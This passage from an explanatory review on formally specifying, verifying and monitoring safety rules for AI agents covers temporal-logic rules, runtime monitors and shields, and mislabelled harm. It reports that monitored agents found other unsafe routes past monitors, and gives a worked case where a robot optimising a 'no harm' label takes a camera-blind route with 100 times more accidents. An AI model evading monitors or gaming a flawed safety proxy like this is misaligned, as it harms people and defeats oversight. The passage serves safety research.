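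The move to software suits verification because a program's code supplies the list of transitions. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs' models again did not include.

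As proofs become easier to produce, risk also shifts to the specifications and assumptions behind them. Ammann writes that trust concentrates there as proof search grows, so people have to audit them carefully. The thesis lists as unsolved a problem that Dickson had also raised, which is how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

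In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and a rule as a temporal formula interpreted over finite runs. Given the formula and a correct description of the states, a checker can establish that a plan obeys the rule. However, they conclude that no existing system provides formally grounded guarantees for the safety of a whole task.

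One of their examples of an ordering rule is that authentication must come before access to data. In LTL it is G ¬access ∨ (¬access U authenticate), so the agent either never accesses the data or authenticates first. A monitor needs to store only whether authentication has happened, and it blocks every earlier request for data. This works without any samples for as long as the agent runs, whatever the language model proposes. The learnability limit is irrelevant because nobody has to learn how the environment behaves. This requires that every route to the data pass through the monitor and that the monitor recognise each request.

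A monitor can do less with other rules. Suppose an agent must eventually close every support ticket it opens, G (open → F closed). While the agent keeps running, no sequence of steps violates the rule, because the agent may still close the ticket later, and no sequence confirms it, because the agent may open another ticket and never close it. A monitor also cannot confirm F goal before the agent reaches the goal. A fixed last step guarantees a verdict on both rules, but if a ticket is still open at that step, the agent has no action left to close it.

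Even a safety rule is enforceable only while the agent still has a safe action. On the row of five tiles, a monitor that blocks only steps into the water would let the robot walk from C to D, where the current carries it into the water. To stop the robot at C, the monitor needs a world model that includes the current, which makes it a shield. A monitor for a software agent would make the same mistake if it blocked deletions but not the scheduling of deletions.

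According to Dantas and colleagues, monitoring during execution is the most mature enforcement method. It reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In a study of transaction agents, monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. Repeated attempts alone make such a monitor weak. If each attempt has an independent 6 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts have a 46 per cent chance of at least one success.

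Specification is the other bottleneck. On one benchmark, 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. PDDL is not a temporal logic, so the figure may differ for LTL. Whatever the rate, a verifier given a wrong translation can correctly prove that a system meets the wrong specification. These numbers are illustrations more than estimates. The review gives the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest possible rating, since each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

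### "Never harm", as labelled

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. Learnability results and proofs relative to a world model both take the labelling function as given. If the labels are wrong, the results and proofs can still hold while the agent does harm.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot can take one of two routes. On the route through the main hall, its camera covers everything, and it knocks someone over once in 10,000 trips. On the back route, it knocks someone over once in 100 trips, always at a blind corner where the camera can't see the fall. The labelling function marks a state as "harm" when the camera shows a person falling, and the objective is G ¬harm.

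A robot that always uses the hall will eventually knock someone over on camera, so its satisfaction probability is 0. On the back route the label never becomes true, and the satisfaction probability is 1. The best policy for the formula therefore always takes the back route, where accidents are 100 times as frequent. A model checker that knew all the probabilities exactly would certify this policy. A deadline makes no difference to the choice:

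| Over 1,000 trips | Main hall | Back route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying "no harm", as labelled | 0.905 | 1 |
| Average number of people knocked over | 0.1 | 10 |

Testing the labels before training might not reveal the problem. Suppose the robot takes the back route on one trip in 10,000 during tests, and human observers check every trip. They find that the labels catch 99 per cent of falls and are wrong on one trip in a million. After training, the robot always takes the back route, where the labels catch no falls and are wrong on one trip in 100.

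Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for systems that are good at planning.

The arithmetic behind the example is simple. If the labels miss a harmful event with probability at most m per step, then

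P(harm within H steps) ≤ P(labelled harm within H steps) + mH.

Learning and verification can reduce the first term on the right. The second depends on the labels, and the value of m has to hold for the agent's final policy. In the hospital, the tests give m = 0.000001, which adds 0.001 over 1,000 trips. Under the trained policy, m is 0.01, so the second term is 10. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bound then gives no information. Collecting more samples with the same labels doesn't correct the labelling errors.

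Dalrymple and colleagues discuss one way to improve the labels, which is to use a conservative predicate that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The hospital could count every entry into the blind corner as harm. This rules out the back route, provided that someone knows about the blind corner. But the hall still has a satisfaction probability of 0, so if the robot may stay at its dock, the policy most likely to satisfy the formula is to deliver nothing. A specification that allows at most 0.2 expected falls per 1,000 trips would accept the hall. Ammann gives a related specification, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

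Another way is to specify the behaviour of the whole system, which can be easier than defining when a classifier is right. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can formalise safety for a driverless car without formally defining correct object detection. For the delivery robot, the rule could limit the force on its bumper. A force sensor would also register collisions in the blind corner, but not a patient who falls while trying to get out of the way.

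Harm is also a vague concept, with cases on which reasonable people disagree. For a chatbot, Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that it never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this needs a reliable way of extracting the system's beliefs. The specification could instead be learned from human choices, but most kinds of data fail to single out one reward function, even in unlimited amounts. The two buttons can be told apart as soon as one press works, but no number of observed choices can distinguish two reward functions that predict the same choices.

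### Which claims the limit affects

The table sorts the claims by what they depend on. "The limit" means the theorem that infinite-horizon formulas are not PAC-learnable.

| Claim | What must hold | Does the limit bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy satisfies G safe in this world model | The proof is correct | No. The model supplies the transitions. |
| The policy satisfies G safe in the real environment | The model also includes every transition that can happen, and the labels are right | Not on the proof, but samples cannot show that the model is complete. |
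| The policy stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ | The model is wrong with probability at most ε per step | No, but testing for a small ε takes about 3/ε clean steps. |
| The controller never issues a forbidden command | The proof covers all inputs, and the hardware works as specified | No. The environment does not matter. |
| A monitor prevents every violation of a safety rule | The monitor detects the danger while a safe action remains | Only if the monitor has to learn from samples which actions are dangerous. |
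| A monitor confirms in advance that the agent will reach the goal | No monitor can do this from a finite record alone | The obstacle is separate: the agent may still succeed or fail later. |
| A learned policy is near-optimal for G safe, with a sample budget fixed in advance | The designer knows something about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability | Yes, directly. |
| A learned policy is near-optimal for H steps, or with a fixed discount | There are enough samples, and the environment is small or has suitable structure | No, though the number of samples may be impractical. |
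| An agent that satisfies "never harm" does no harm | The labels are right in the situations that the final policy brings about | No. Even a perfect learner or verifier inherits the labels' errors. |
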